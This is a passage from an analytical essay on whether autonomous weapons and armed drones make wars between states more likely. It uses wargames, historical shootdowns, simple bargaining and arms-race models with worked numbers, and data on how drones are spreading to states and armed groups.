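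One of the teams that had lost a drone proposed to condemn the attacker at the United Nations and threaten sanctions, send fighter jets to escort future drones, and threaten force if another drone was attacked. Escorts would put pilots back in danger, and the threat of force would make it harder to hold back after another loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated attacks seriously reduce a state's ability to operate, which would happen sooner to a state with few drones.

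The teams also faced a scripted opponent that could not respond to their plans, and their members were planners who did not have to face angry voters as politicians do. A separate survey experiment with military officers supported the wargame's findings.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make leaders more willing to deploy force, but that drone operations are less likely to grow into broader conflicts than similar crewed operations. Whether total escalation rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Rivals may also be quicker to shoot at a drone, as four of the seven teams in the reconnaissance wargame expected.

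Suppose a state flies 100 crewed missions, loses one aircraft to enemy fire, and has a 50% chance of retaliating with a strike. With drones, it flies 300 missions and loses 15. Drones then reduce the expected number of strikes only if the state retaliates for fewer than one in 30 drone losses. These numbers are invented, but they show why a drone loss has to be much less provocative than the loss of a crew for drones to make crises safer overall.

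### Real shoot-downs

The closest real comparison is between two Turkish shootdowns of Russian aircraft in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Both incidents involved the same two governments, which rules out many other explanations for Russia's different responses. But the jet was also a combat aircraft, so the pilot's death may not explain the whole difference.

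Iran's destruction of an American RQ-4 Global Hawk in June 2019 was a harder test because the drone cost $130 million and relations were already tense after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyber attack. According to The World (2022), the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war.

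The loss of an unarmed machine still brought the United States close to an attack, even if the lack of American deaths helped to stop it. Trump said the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due. He had learned that they might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

The loss of a crewed aircraft often leads to little escalation too. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of crewed and uncrewed American military aircraft outside combat zones. Lin-Greenberg writes that the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage. After losing a crew, it usually did no more than issue a strong diplomatic protest. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large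 force but did not strike.

This record suggests that the wargame exaggerates the difference, since all three teams with a crewed loss chose to strike. It also suggests that governments show restraint partly because they can pretend a drone was never there, which is harder when the other side holds their pilot.

### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Like a remotely piloted drone, an autonomous weapon has no crew on board, so any extra willingness to use force that comes from sparing soldiers should carry over. The effect could be larger, because most of the evidence for an effect on the public comes from replacing ground troops, and autonomous weapons might eventually do jobs on the ground that today's aircraft cannot. If autonomous weapons also win more often, that could matter even more, because Lin-Greenberg's participants responded strongly to the chance of success. The moral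 arguments that moved Russian opinion might work in the opposite direction if many people object to machines that choose whom to kill.

These experiments are weaker evidence about full-scale war. Their scenarios involve a single strike or a reconnaissance flight, and Walsh and Schulzke's main scenario involves militants who could do little to retaliate against the United States. Someone who approves of a drone strike on a camp in Yemen might not support an invasion, or a war in which the enemy could bomb American cities.

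The finding that drone losses provoke less retaliation is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. The aircraft in the wargames was unarmed, and so was the Global Hawk, whereas autonomous weapons attack things and often people. A state may tolerate losing such a weapon, but a rival whose soldiers it has killed still has a reason to retaliate. Nothing in the wargames suggests that a state would respond more mildly to the deaths of its own people because a machine had killed them. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that the use of armed drones could worsen crises between states or even cause them. Lin-Greenberg also cites a view opposed to his finding, that cheap drones supporting conventional forces make it easier to reopen frozen conflicts.

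## What changes when the rival has them too?

Each argument about the one-sided case depended on the opponent lacking something. The weak state that Simmons-Edler and colleagues described could no longer kill the invader's soldiers, the target in Sterbenz and Trager's model had no autonomous weapons, and Gartzke's weaker side had only people to send against machines. In the bargaining example, A's cost of war fell while B's stayed the same.

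A rival with its own autonomous weapons can fight machines with machines, so it loses less in a war and is more willing to resist. It may also be able to strike the attacker's territory, which makes it more dangerous to attack. These two changes push the risk of war in opposite directions.

### The bargaining example with machines on both sides

In the example, A makes a single demand, knowing only that B's cost of war lies between *L* and *H*. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier results, with costs as shares of the prize. The last three show what happens when B's cost falls too.

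| Whose cost falls | A's cost | B's cost | A's demand above *p* | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.12 | 10% |
| A's halves | 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.135 | 17.5% |
| Both halve | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Both fall by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 0.12 | 25% |
| B's halves | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0% |

The reason is easier to see if *w* stands for *H* − *L*, the width of A's uncertainty about B's cost. The earlier formula then becomes

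probability of war = ½ × [1 − (*a* + *L*)/*w*]

The sum *a* + *L* is the lowest possible combined cost of a war to the two sides. The risk therefore depends on the size of this minimum relative to A's uncertainty, and it is zero whenever the minimum is at least as large as the uncertainty.

If both sides' costs halve, the uncertainty halves too, and the ratio of the minimum joint cost to the uncertainty stays at 0.8. A makes a smaller demand, and B refuses it as often as before. If both sides save 0.03, the minimum joint cost falls from 0.16 to 0.10, but the uncertainty stays at 0.20. A makes the same demand as at the start, but B now refuses whenever its cost is between 0.07 and 0.12, a quarter of the range.

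If only B's cost halves, the minimum joint cost is 0.11, which exceeds the uncertainty of 0.10, so A has no reason to gamble. Raising its demand by 0.001 would gain A 0.001 but add a 1% chance of losing 0.11, an expected loss of 0.0011.

In the more realistic case where both states have autonomous weapons, the effect depends on what A is unsure about. A may not know how much B's government minds losing soldiers. If machines halve the number of soldiers at risk, they halve both the burden of those losses on B's government and A's uncertainty about it. But A may instead be unsure how B's voters would react to bombed cities, and using machines at the front doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

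When both sides save 0.03, the average war destroys 0.125 of the prize, down from 0.17 at the start. But wars are two and a half times as likely, so the two sides' combined expected loss rises from 0.017 to 0.031. If both costs halve instead, the expected loss halves too.

A's chance of winning, *p*, does not appear in the formula. If *p* is 0.6, A initially demands 0.72 of the prize. If better machines raise *p* to 0.7, A demands 0.82. A then offers B 0.1 less, but B also expects 0.1 less from fighting, so it refuses just as often. Military strength changes how the prize is divided but not the risk of war, as long as both sides know how strong they are. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more broadly that having the means to fight does not explain why a state fights, because war is costly and a state also needs a motive.

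That condition is hard to meet when the outcome depends on software. Suppose both governments know that war would cost A 0.06 and B 0.10, but only B knows how good B's machines are. As far as A can tell, its chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

When A raises its demand slightly, it gains that amount if B still accepts. But if B was only just willing to accept, it now fights, and A loses the 0.16 that the deal was saving. A keeps raising its demand until these effects balance, which gives

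probability of war = 1 − (*a* + *b*)/*w*

where *w* is now the width of A's uncertainty about its chance of victory. With these numbers, the risk is 20%. If machines halve both sides' costs and A remains as unsure as before, it jumps to 60%. If A's uncertainty halves as well, the risk returns to 20%.

When both states have autonomous weapons, the effect on the risk of war therefore depends on whether uncertainty shrinks along with the losses they expect from fighting. Both examples exaggerate the danger because they allow A only one demand, while real governments can bargain, spy and watch each other's military exercises before they fight.

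A different kind of model gives a similar result. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), a government and a rebel group divide resources, a random shock changes their relative strength, and either can then declare war. The right division can keep the peace if the possible shocks are small enough, and they have to be smaller when war is less destructive. The model is about civil war, but the same reasoning applies to two states that can't predict how their autonomous weapons will perform.

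Uncertainty may fall if, as Gartzke thought possible, the value of military machines is more predictable than that of the people they replace. But *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that successful commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that may be missing in war, where complexity and uncertainty tend to frustrate ambitious automation. If so, a government may not know how well its own machines would perform, let alone its rival's. At first, automation will probably reduce deaths faster than uncertainty, because a state saves lives as soon as machines replace crews but can't be sure how two automated forces would fare against each other until they fight.

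### A war of machines against machines

Gartzke doubted that losses in a "two-sided techno-war", in which both sides send remotely piloted machines, would stay as low as they were at the start. He compared it with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and the people the computer lists as casualties have to report to disintegration booths. That war tests resolve, because each side keeps losing people until one gives up, but it reveals nothing about real military strength. A battle between machines shows whose machines are better, but little about how much either government would endure to win.

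Losing expensive equipment reveals some resolve, but governments buy these machines partly to limit what they can lose. Gartzke reasoned that two governments able to estimate the value of each other's machines should be able to reach a deal before fighting. If they fight anyway, they probably disagree about something that destroying machines won't settle, such as how much each wants the prize or how many of its people each would let die.

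Suppose one side destroys the other's entire robot army. If the issue is minor, the loser may concede. Otherwise it can refuse and build more machines, perhaps better ones. The winner then has to offer generous terms or find something else to attack.

Gartzke expected factories to be the next target, because a country's military power would come from them more than from its population. If robots also staffed the factories, this stage might kill few people. But a government that has lost its army and its factories can still refuse the winner's demands, and the winner would then be tempted to attack civilians. The losing side has a similar temptation earlier, because it may do better by attacking people once its machines start losing.

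Gartzke supported this with two earlier wars. In 1991, coalition aircraft bombed Iraq heavily, but that alone did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States hoped that precise bombing would avoid the casualties of trench warfare, but they turned to bombing cities because their crews could seldom hit military targets. Modern weapons are much more accurate, but Gartzke argued that accuracy doesn't remove the reason for hurting civilians when an enemy refuses to give in.

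The argument is weaker when states are fighting over land. Gartzke himself distinguished coercion, which requires the loser to comply, from conquest, which does not. A government can refuse to change a policy even after losing its machines, but its refusal matters much less if the winner's machines already occupy the disputed territory. A ground offensive eventually drove Iraq out of Kuwait without Saddam's consent. A victory by machines might therefore settle a border dispute, at least until the loser rebuilds.

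Gartzke thought that small attacks meant to wear down a rival could become almost continuous, and that some might escalate as each side dared the other to back down. He also thought disputes would last longer, because losers could rearm. Fewer people could die if machines fought in empty places, and winners would have less military reason to expel or massacre a defeated population if it no longer supplied the soldiers for the next war. But attacks on cities could easily cause more deaths than these two changes prevented.

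A government that foresaw all this would count the cost of the whole war, including the attacks on its cities, and autonomous weapons might hardly reduce that cost. The danger is that a government counts only the opening phase. In the one-sided bargaining example, if A's true cost is 0.10 and A knows it, its best demand carries no risk of war. If A wrongly believes the cost is 0.03, it makes a demand that carries a 17.5% risk.

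Gartzke also allowed for a more peaceful outcome. In the First World War, Britain and Germany kept their battle fleets in port for most of the war because they were too valuable to risk. If robot forces became equally valuable, governments might refuse to send them into battle. They might then go back to using human soldiers or avoid war altogether. Governments seem more likely to hold back a small fleet of costly machines than millions of cheap ones.

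### When the prize is a third country

Major powers may also confront each other over a third country, which one wants to attack and the other might defend. The RAND dissertation that studied Russian public opinion also modelled this situation and identified three ways autonomous weapons may make war more likely: they can improve a state's prospects of success, lower the economic costs of war and increase the political benefits of fighting. According to the dissertation, none of these effects is guaranteed, but each would make American competitors slightly more inclined to use force against a third country.

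When both powers have the weapons, equal improvements should have little net effect on either side's chance of winning, because one side's chance can rise only if the other's falls. Lower costs and larger political benefits don't cancel out, because both sides can have them at once.

The dissertation advises the United States to develop technology that improves its chances of success and makes mobilisation cheaper, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. This would make its commitment to the third country more believable and so deter an attack.

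A simple example, separate from the dissertation's model, shows why prospects of success matter so much. Suppose the third country is worth 1 to an aggressor. If nobody defends it, the aggressor loses 0.1 in taking it and ends up 0.9 better off. If the other major power intervenes, the aggressor has a 40% chance of winning and loses 0.5 in the fighting either way, so on average it ends up 0.1 worse off. It attacks unless it thinks intervention is more than 90% likely.

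Now suppose machines cut the aggressor's losses from fighting the defender from 0.5 to 0.3. The aggressor then expects a net gain of 0.1 even if the defender intervenes, so no promise to intervene can deter it, however believable. Reducing the defender's losses doesn't help, because that only makes intervention more likely. But if the defender's machines reduce the aggressor's chance of winning to 20%, the aggressor again expects a net loss of 0.1, and a believable promise deters it as before.

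Cheaper mobilisation probably matters because a government has to pay to mobilise during the crisis, even if no war follows, whereas it pays for fighting only if there is a war. If mobilising is expensive, the government may wait until the aggressor has already taken the territory.

The dissertation's advice addresses a different doubt from Sterbenz and Trager's argument, although the two seem to conflict. Sterbenz and Trager argued that sending cheap machines does little to prove resolve when war itself would bring heavy losses. Cheap mobilisation helps if the aggressor doubts that the defender can arrive in time, but the defender may still need a tripwire force if the aggressor doubts its willingness to accept heavy losses.

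The same technology could also help an aggressor. Machines that can quickly reach a threatened country to defend it may also be able to invade it quickly, and a rival that sees them moving can't be sure which their owner intends.

### How the offence-defence balance changes with numbers

The chance of winning also depends on who attacks. Older definitions of the offence-defence balance often assumed that an attacker needs a fixed ratio of forces, such as three to one, however large the armies are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when both sides build larger forces, the increase first helps the attacker in a ground invasion and later helps the defender.

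In their model, a defender guards a front without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points. It must outnumber the defender at each of those points to break through, but only a limited number of forces can be used effectively there. The table uses their example of ten points, each with room for one unit of force per side, and an attacker that needs twice the defender's forces to break through.

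| Units on each side | Defending force at each point | Attacking force that breaks through | Share of the attacking force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

When each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a single point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. When each side has three, the attacker strikes three points and gets 0.4 units through at each. When each side has five, the defender has enough at every point to stop the largest force that can fit there.

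The number of attackers that get through rises at first, but the share that gets through falls from the start. The attacker's early advantage therefore matters most when an invasion needs a force of a certain size, for instance to capture a capital, and less when the attacker cares about the proportion of its army it loses.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that France's defeat in 1940 might fit this pattern. The Maginot Line, a string of French border fortifications, did not cover the frontier with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

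Missile attacks on a warship seem to follow a different pattern. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles produce one hit on average, and 100 produce ten. Adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way if the defender filled the air around the ship with them.

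Drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate, may fall somewhere in between. A swarm sent to attack a target could at first overwhelm its defences, as missiles do. But defending drones could hover around the target and destroy several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this "plausible but far from certain". Their argument also assumes that other drones are the main defence against a swarm, which may be wrong if guns or other weapons work better.

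If swarms follow the invasion pattern, a drone race could become more dangerous before it becomes safer. Nobody knows how many drones it would take to reach the turning point. Better surveillance could also change the result, because the invasion model assumes the defender can't tell where the attack will come. A defender whose drones watch the entire front could send reinforcements to the right place and would need fewer forces to defend it.

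Cheap drones can also make war more expensive by threatening costly equipment. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that assumptions about deterrence and escalation break down when a weapon costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one costing millions. This can help the defender, because an invading army has to expose its tanks and ships, or the attacker, because the defender's airfields can't move. When both sides have such weapons, both may lose more in a war. In the bargaining example, greater losses for both sides reduce the risk of war unless uncertainty grows too.

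### Can an advantage for attackers make states better off?

Many scholars expect an offensive advantage to be bad for everyone because it worsens the security dilemma. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe agreed that it makes war more likely, but argued that a very large offensive advantage can leave states better off than a moderate one.

Their model has two identical states that divide their income between arms and consumption, observe each other's arms, and then decide whether to attack. War eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer needs an army. The attacker wins with probability

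*mA*/(*mA* + *D*)

where *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's arms and *m* measures the offensive advantage. With equal arms, an attacker wins 25% of the time if *m* is one third, half the time if *m* is 1, and 75% of the time if *m* is 3.

As in Fearon's model of arming, states need larger armies to keep the peace as *m* rises, and they fight once deterrence costs too much. If war comes, extra arms are most useful when *m* is close to 1, so that is when states put the largest share of their resources into the war.

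As *m* rises further, striking first matters more than having a larger army, so states spend less on arms. A large offensive advantage makes wars more likely, but they are smaller and end sooner because fewer attacks stall. Bressler and colleagues therefore found that welfare, which they measured as the value of both states' present and future payoffs, first falls and then rises as the offensive advantage grows.

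They used German rearmament as an example of how costly a heavily armed peace can be. Military spending rose from 1% of national output in 1933 to 20% in 1938, and many cities rationed butter and meat. One historian they cited concluded that rearmament on this scale made war hard to avoid. But Hitler was rearming to conquer, so the German case is weak evidence that the economic burden alone would have led to war.

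The result about offensive advantage doesn't apply if war is so costly that even certain victory isn't worth it. Bressler and colleagues call this the "Pyrrhic victory condition". In their model, it holds when the cost of war is more than the value of ruling the rival's territory, discounted because it comes later, plus half the value of the disputed issues. Suppose the territory is worth 0.5 of a state's income, the issues are worth 0.2, and states value next period's income at 90% of today's. Neither state would attack if war cost more than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 of its income, spread over the same periods as the gains.

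In that example, if machines cut the cost of war from 0.60 to 0.50, the offence-defence balance would matter again. Nuclear weapons can keep the cost above the threshold if both states could retaliate after an attack. Cheap autonomous weapons could therefore change the choices of two states without nuclear weapons but have little effect on whether nuclear powers fight a full-scale war.

The model is a poor reason to welcome weapons that favour attackers. Part of the improvement comes from eliminating one of the states, which ends the rivalry. The model gives the eliminated state a payoff of zero, however badly the winner treats its people. Bressler and colleagues wrote that states are best off when defence has a large advantage. They warned that leaders often overestimate their chances of a quick victory, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded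 Iran in 1980.

### When matched forces deter

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected peer states with autonomous weapons to fight more small clashes, which might escalate. The main counterargument is that a rival with similar weapons can punish an attack, so both governments become cautious again.

Sterbenz and Trager expected autonomous weapons to have a fairly small effect on crises between states that can still do heavy damage to each other. They called a relationship symmetric when war would do about the same damage to both sides, regardless of how much either wants what is in dispute. Most of that damage would still occur if the states fought with autonomous weapons.

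Suppose each side in the bargaining example would also suffer damage that machines can't prevent, such as missile strikes on its cities, worth 0.10 of the prize. War then costs A 0.16 and B between 0.20 and 0.40. The minimum joint cost of 0.36 is well above the 0.20 uncertainty about B's cost, so the risk of war is zero. If machines then cut each side's cost by 0.03, the minimum joint cost falls to 0.30 and the risk is still zero. Without this damage, the same cut raised the risk from 10% to 25%.

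A rival's autonomous weapons could themselves do some of this damage. Suppose A's machines have lowered its cost of war to 0.03, and B then acquires long-range drones that can do another 0.03 of damage to A's cities. If B's own cost of war also halves, the risk of war is zero, as in the last row of the first table. B is more willing to fight, but A knows this and has more to lose, so A makes a smaller demand.

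B's weapons deter A only if they threaten something A values. Short-range drones that can only destroy A's machines may help B defend itself, but they don't put A's population at risk. Weapons that can reach A's cities deter better, but B could also use them to start a war, which makes the security dilemma worse.

The example also allows only A to make demands. Once B can fight with smaller losses, it may start making demands too. Suppose A would once have won a war with probability 0.7 and holds 0.7 of the territory. B's new weapons reduce that probability to 0.5, and in a war B would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the territory. B now expects 0.4 from fighting, more than the 0.3 it holds, so it has a reason to challenge the division. B has created a new dispute by matching A's weapons, though the two could still settle it by agreeing on a new division.

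*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* also gives a reason to doubt that equal forces are always safest. In its model, unequal arms can deter war because the weaker side knows it would probably lose even with the best possible luck. Two sides of nearly equal strength will accept only a nearly equal division of resources, so matching forces are more likely to keep the peace when resources are already divided almost equally.

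Deterrence may also work better against large wars than small ones. If neither government believes the other would bomb cities over a few destroyed drones, both could risk small attacks, expecting the other to stop short of a major war. This resembles the frequent skirmishes that Gartzke expected, and the risk of a major war would then depend on how often skirmishes escalate.

Researchers have done little to measure that risk. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observed that the effect of autonomous weapons on peace and stability had received little systematic study compared with their technical, legal and ethical implications. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, recommended revising deterrence theory to account for AI, running more wargames, and evaluating how far new weapons and new ways of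 using them could cause escalation.

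## What changes when many states have them?

A third state with autonomous weapons gives each of the first two another rival to arm against, and it adds two more pairs of states that could fight. It can also take sides in their dispute or sell weapons to one of them.

### Richardson's model with more than two states

In Richardson's model of two states, arms level off if the burden of existing arms outweighs fear of the rival. Suppose instead that there are *n* identical states and that each reacts to all the others. Each then has *n* − 1 rivals, and the equation for its arms becomes

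d*x*/d*t* = *g* − (*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*)*x*

As before, *g* is grievance, *a* is fatigue and *k* is the reaction to one rival's arms. If *a* is larger than (*n* − 1)*k*, each state's arms settle at *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*). The table shows an example with *g* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, in which every state starts with no arms.

| Number of states | Arms per state after 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
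| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 63.9 | none, grows without limit |

The four states in the last row are no more hostile than the two in the first, but each has three rivals instead of one. With these values, the race settles only with three or fewer states. For it to settle with ten, *k* would have to fall from 0.2 to below 0.056.

This result depends on every state arming against every other. If each state armed only against its most heavily armed rival, the final level would be 3.3 however many states there were. If the states were arranged in a ring and each armed only against its two neighbours, it would be 10. The final level therefore depends on how many rivals each state arms against, and long-range drones can raise that number by bringing more countries within reach.

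Alliances lower the level of arms. Suppose the four states form two alliances of two, and each ignores its ally's arms. Each then arms against only two rivals, and the level settles at 10 units instead of growing without limit. If each state also relies on its ally, and builds 0.1 units less per year for every unit the ally has, the level falls to 5. This is free-riding, in which a state benefits from something others pay for. It slows the race, but it can also leave an alliance too weak to deter an attack.

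### Counting the pairs that could fight

When more states have autonomous weapons, conflicts can become more frequent even if each pair of states becomes less likely to fight, because there are more pairs. Five states make 10 pairs, and ten states make 45. Suppose five states have the weapons and each pair has a 1% chance of a conflict in a given year. That gives 0.10 expected conflicts a year, or one every ten years. If five more states get the weapons and the risk per pair halves to 0.5%, the expected number still rises to 0.225 a year, or one about every four and a half years. The risk per pair would have to fall to about 0.22% to keep the expected number at 0.10.

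An individual state's expected conflicts rise only from 0.04 to 0.045 a year, because it used to belong to 4 pairs, each with a 1% annual chance of conflict, and now belongs to 9 pairs at 0.5% each.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the weapons, because it treats the 35 new pairs as if they could not have fought before. A fairer comparison would include all ten states throughout and change only how many have autonomous weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pair's yearly risk is 0.4% if neither state has them, 1% if only one does and 0.5% if both do.

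| States with the weapons | Pairs where neither has them | One-sided pairs | Two-sided pairs | Expected conflicts a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 28 | 16 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 28 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.23 |

The danger peaks when half the states have the weapons, because that is when one-sided pairs are most numerous, and it falls as more states get them. This peak assumes that one-sided pairs are the most likely to fight, which may be wrong if weak states usually give in. The last row is higher than the first only if two states with the weapons are more likely to fight than two without them. If the two-sided risk were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the final figure would be 0.135, lower than at the start. The bargaining examples with machines on both sides gave no general answer about whether two states with the weapons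 are more likely to fight.

This count leaves out geography, alliances and free-riding. Most pairs of states have no quarrel or are too far apart to fight. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), research on rivalry finds that roughly 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars. The count also treats each pair's risk as independent, but allies can join a war, and bystanders may leave it to others to resist an aggressor.

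### How fast the weapons are spreading

No public register shows which states have autonomous weapons. The closest substitute is the spread of large armed drones, which people steer remotely. The British organisation Drone Wars tracks medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) listed 26 states that had them in May 2022, though four of these may not have had working ones. Its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, lists more than 30. Turkey is now the main exporter. Since the start of 2021, it has supplied 24 states with their first armed drones and sold drones to another eight that already had some.

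Some states with armed drones have done little with them. The Maldives flies maritime patrols, and Kazakhstan appears to have bought its Chinese drones for prestige. But of the 22 states that were definitely operating armed drones in 2022, 11 had used them to strike across a border. In October 2026, Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on Nigerien territory, which Chad denied. The same month, an Ethiopian drone strike targeted Eritrean troops in Tigray.

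Counting pairs of states on the same list can be misleading, because one pair in a dispute matters more than dozens with nothing to fight about. Albania and Bangladesh both own Bayraktar drones and have no quarrel with each other. Morocco and Algeria both own armed drones and are at odds over Western Sahara, and Algeria has accused Morocco of killing three people in an air strike on trucks on its soil.

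Much of the spread of drones in Africa is recent. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) describes a data set of 1,959 drones that 34 African countries have acquired from 21 supplier countries since 1980. More than half of them, 1,054, date from 2020 or later. The busiest years were 2020, with 237 drones, and 2022, with 247. The other years since 2020 averaged fewer than 130 each, so purchases may have peaked, although recent deals may be missing from the records.

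Drone Wars leaves out loitering munitions and other one-way attack drones, so its lists understate how many states can attack with uncrewed aircraft. These cheaper weapons have spread through wars and partnerships as well as ordinary sales. Iran exported them to Russia for use against Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues report that lessons from that war were applied to systems that later reached the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian site that builds the same type of Iranian drone.

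Armed groups have taken up drones even faster than states. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, found in 2025 that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time that year. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, puts the number of groups that have drones at just over 65. That figure is probably older, and ACLED's total includes gangs and militias that may have used a drone only once. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The country's defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in those years.

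These numbers make it less plausible that a rich state can fight from a distance without being hit back. Goxho (2026) argues that cheap drones are undermining the assumptions behind "remote warfare", the Western practice, since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, of relying on drones and local partners to avoid casualties.

### Is the technology easy to copy?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that drones would spread more slowly than most people expected. Building an advanced drone takes industrial experience that few countries have, and using it well takes trained crews, communications and bases. Even rich countries with capable militaries had struggled. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), thought that military AI would spread quickly if armed forces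 could adapt commercial software, and that the first state to use it would soon lose its lead. It would spread more slowly if they needed software made only for war.

Experience with large drones supports much of what Gilli and Gilli wrote. Drone Wars reports that Indonesia spent at least seven years developing an armed drone before it gave up in 2022 and turned to Turkish models. A US military report in 2019 suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working Chinese CH-4. The Libyan National Army, which controls an airbase where journalists found Chinese and Turkish drones, probably needs contractors to fly them. Large drones were difficult to build, but they still spread because exporters sold them ready-made.

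Small drones fit Horowitz's fast case better. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the drones' rapid adoption in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised workshops and networks of people who share what they learn. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that operatives with links to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly attack drones. They add that this route has so far spread human skill but not knowledge of AI.

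Autonomy could remove some of the obstacles that Gilli and Gilli described, since a drone that flies itself doesn't need a trained pilot or a constant radio link. Targeting software is easy to copy, but a small army may not have the data and testing needed to adapt it to a different drone, landscape or enemy.

States with autonomous weapons would also differ in how many they could build. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that using large numbers of uncrewed systems may become more cost-effective as they get cheaper and more capable, which would favour industrial powers. Even Russia gets an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in its drones from China. I therefore expect dozens of states and hundreds of armed groups to have some autonomous weapons within a few years of their becoming reliable, but only a few countries to be able to build millions. Many pairs of opponents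 would then both have autonomous weapons, but in very unequal numbers.

### Can small wars lead to a great-power war?

Most research on AI and war deals with the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, looked at all other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, and asked whether they make a war between great powers more likely. One route is direct. Great powers back opposite sides, the fighting escalates, and nobody manages to stop it. The paper represents this as a product of four factors:

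risk of great-power war = number of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers get involved × chance that this escalates × chance that efforts to calm it fail

The paper gives only the direction in which AI might move each factor, without numbers. When crisis management nearly always works, a small decline in its success rate greatly increases the risk of a great-power war. In an invented example, 20 smaller conflicts start each year, great powers back opposite sides in 20% of them, 10% of those escalate dangerously, and diplomacy fails in 5% of the dangerous cases. The result is 0.02 great-power wars a year, or one every 50 years. If diplomacy's success rate fell from 95% to 90%, the risk would double, just as it would if the number of smaller conflicts doubled.

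The Cold War had dozens of proxy conflicts, and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good management of a risk that was always high. The superpowers had developed communication channels over decades of crises, their leaders had hours to decide, they kept some distance from their proxies, and each recognised the other's nuclear red lines. AI could weaken some of these safeguards, for example if an autonomous weapon mistook a great power's forces for the enemy, or if fabricated videos made it harder to establish what had happened. AI could also improve early warning.

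The Cold War record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If there were 40 such conflicts, each with an independent 7% chance of leading to superpower war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did, so the record can't rule out a risk of several percent per conflict. The count also covers only the superpowers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, so the number of great-power wars is not zero if China was a great power in 1950.

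Weapons testing has a less direct effect. Smaller wars let armies test AI in combat, other states see the results, and great powers then arm against each other faster. Kempkey and colleagues consider the early steps in this sequence close to certain. Both sides in Ukraine have used the war to develop target recognition and drone autonomy. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange the lessons, and several states are spending more on autonomous systems.

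They are much less sure that this leads to war between great powers, and call the increase in risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". The effect depends on whether AI favours attackers, and in Ukraine drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed armoured assaults. Some of the spending may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened without these wars. Arms races don't reliably end in war, although they find the record least reassuring for established rivals such as the United States and China.

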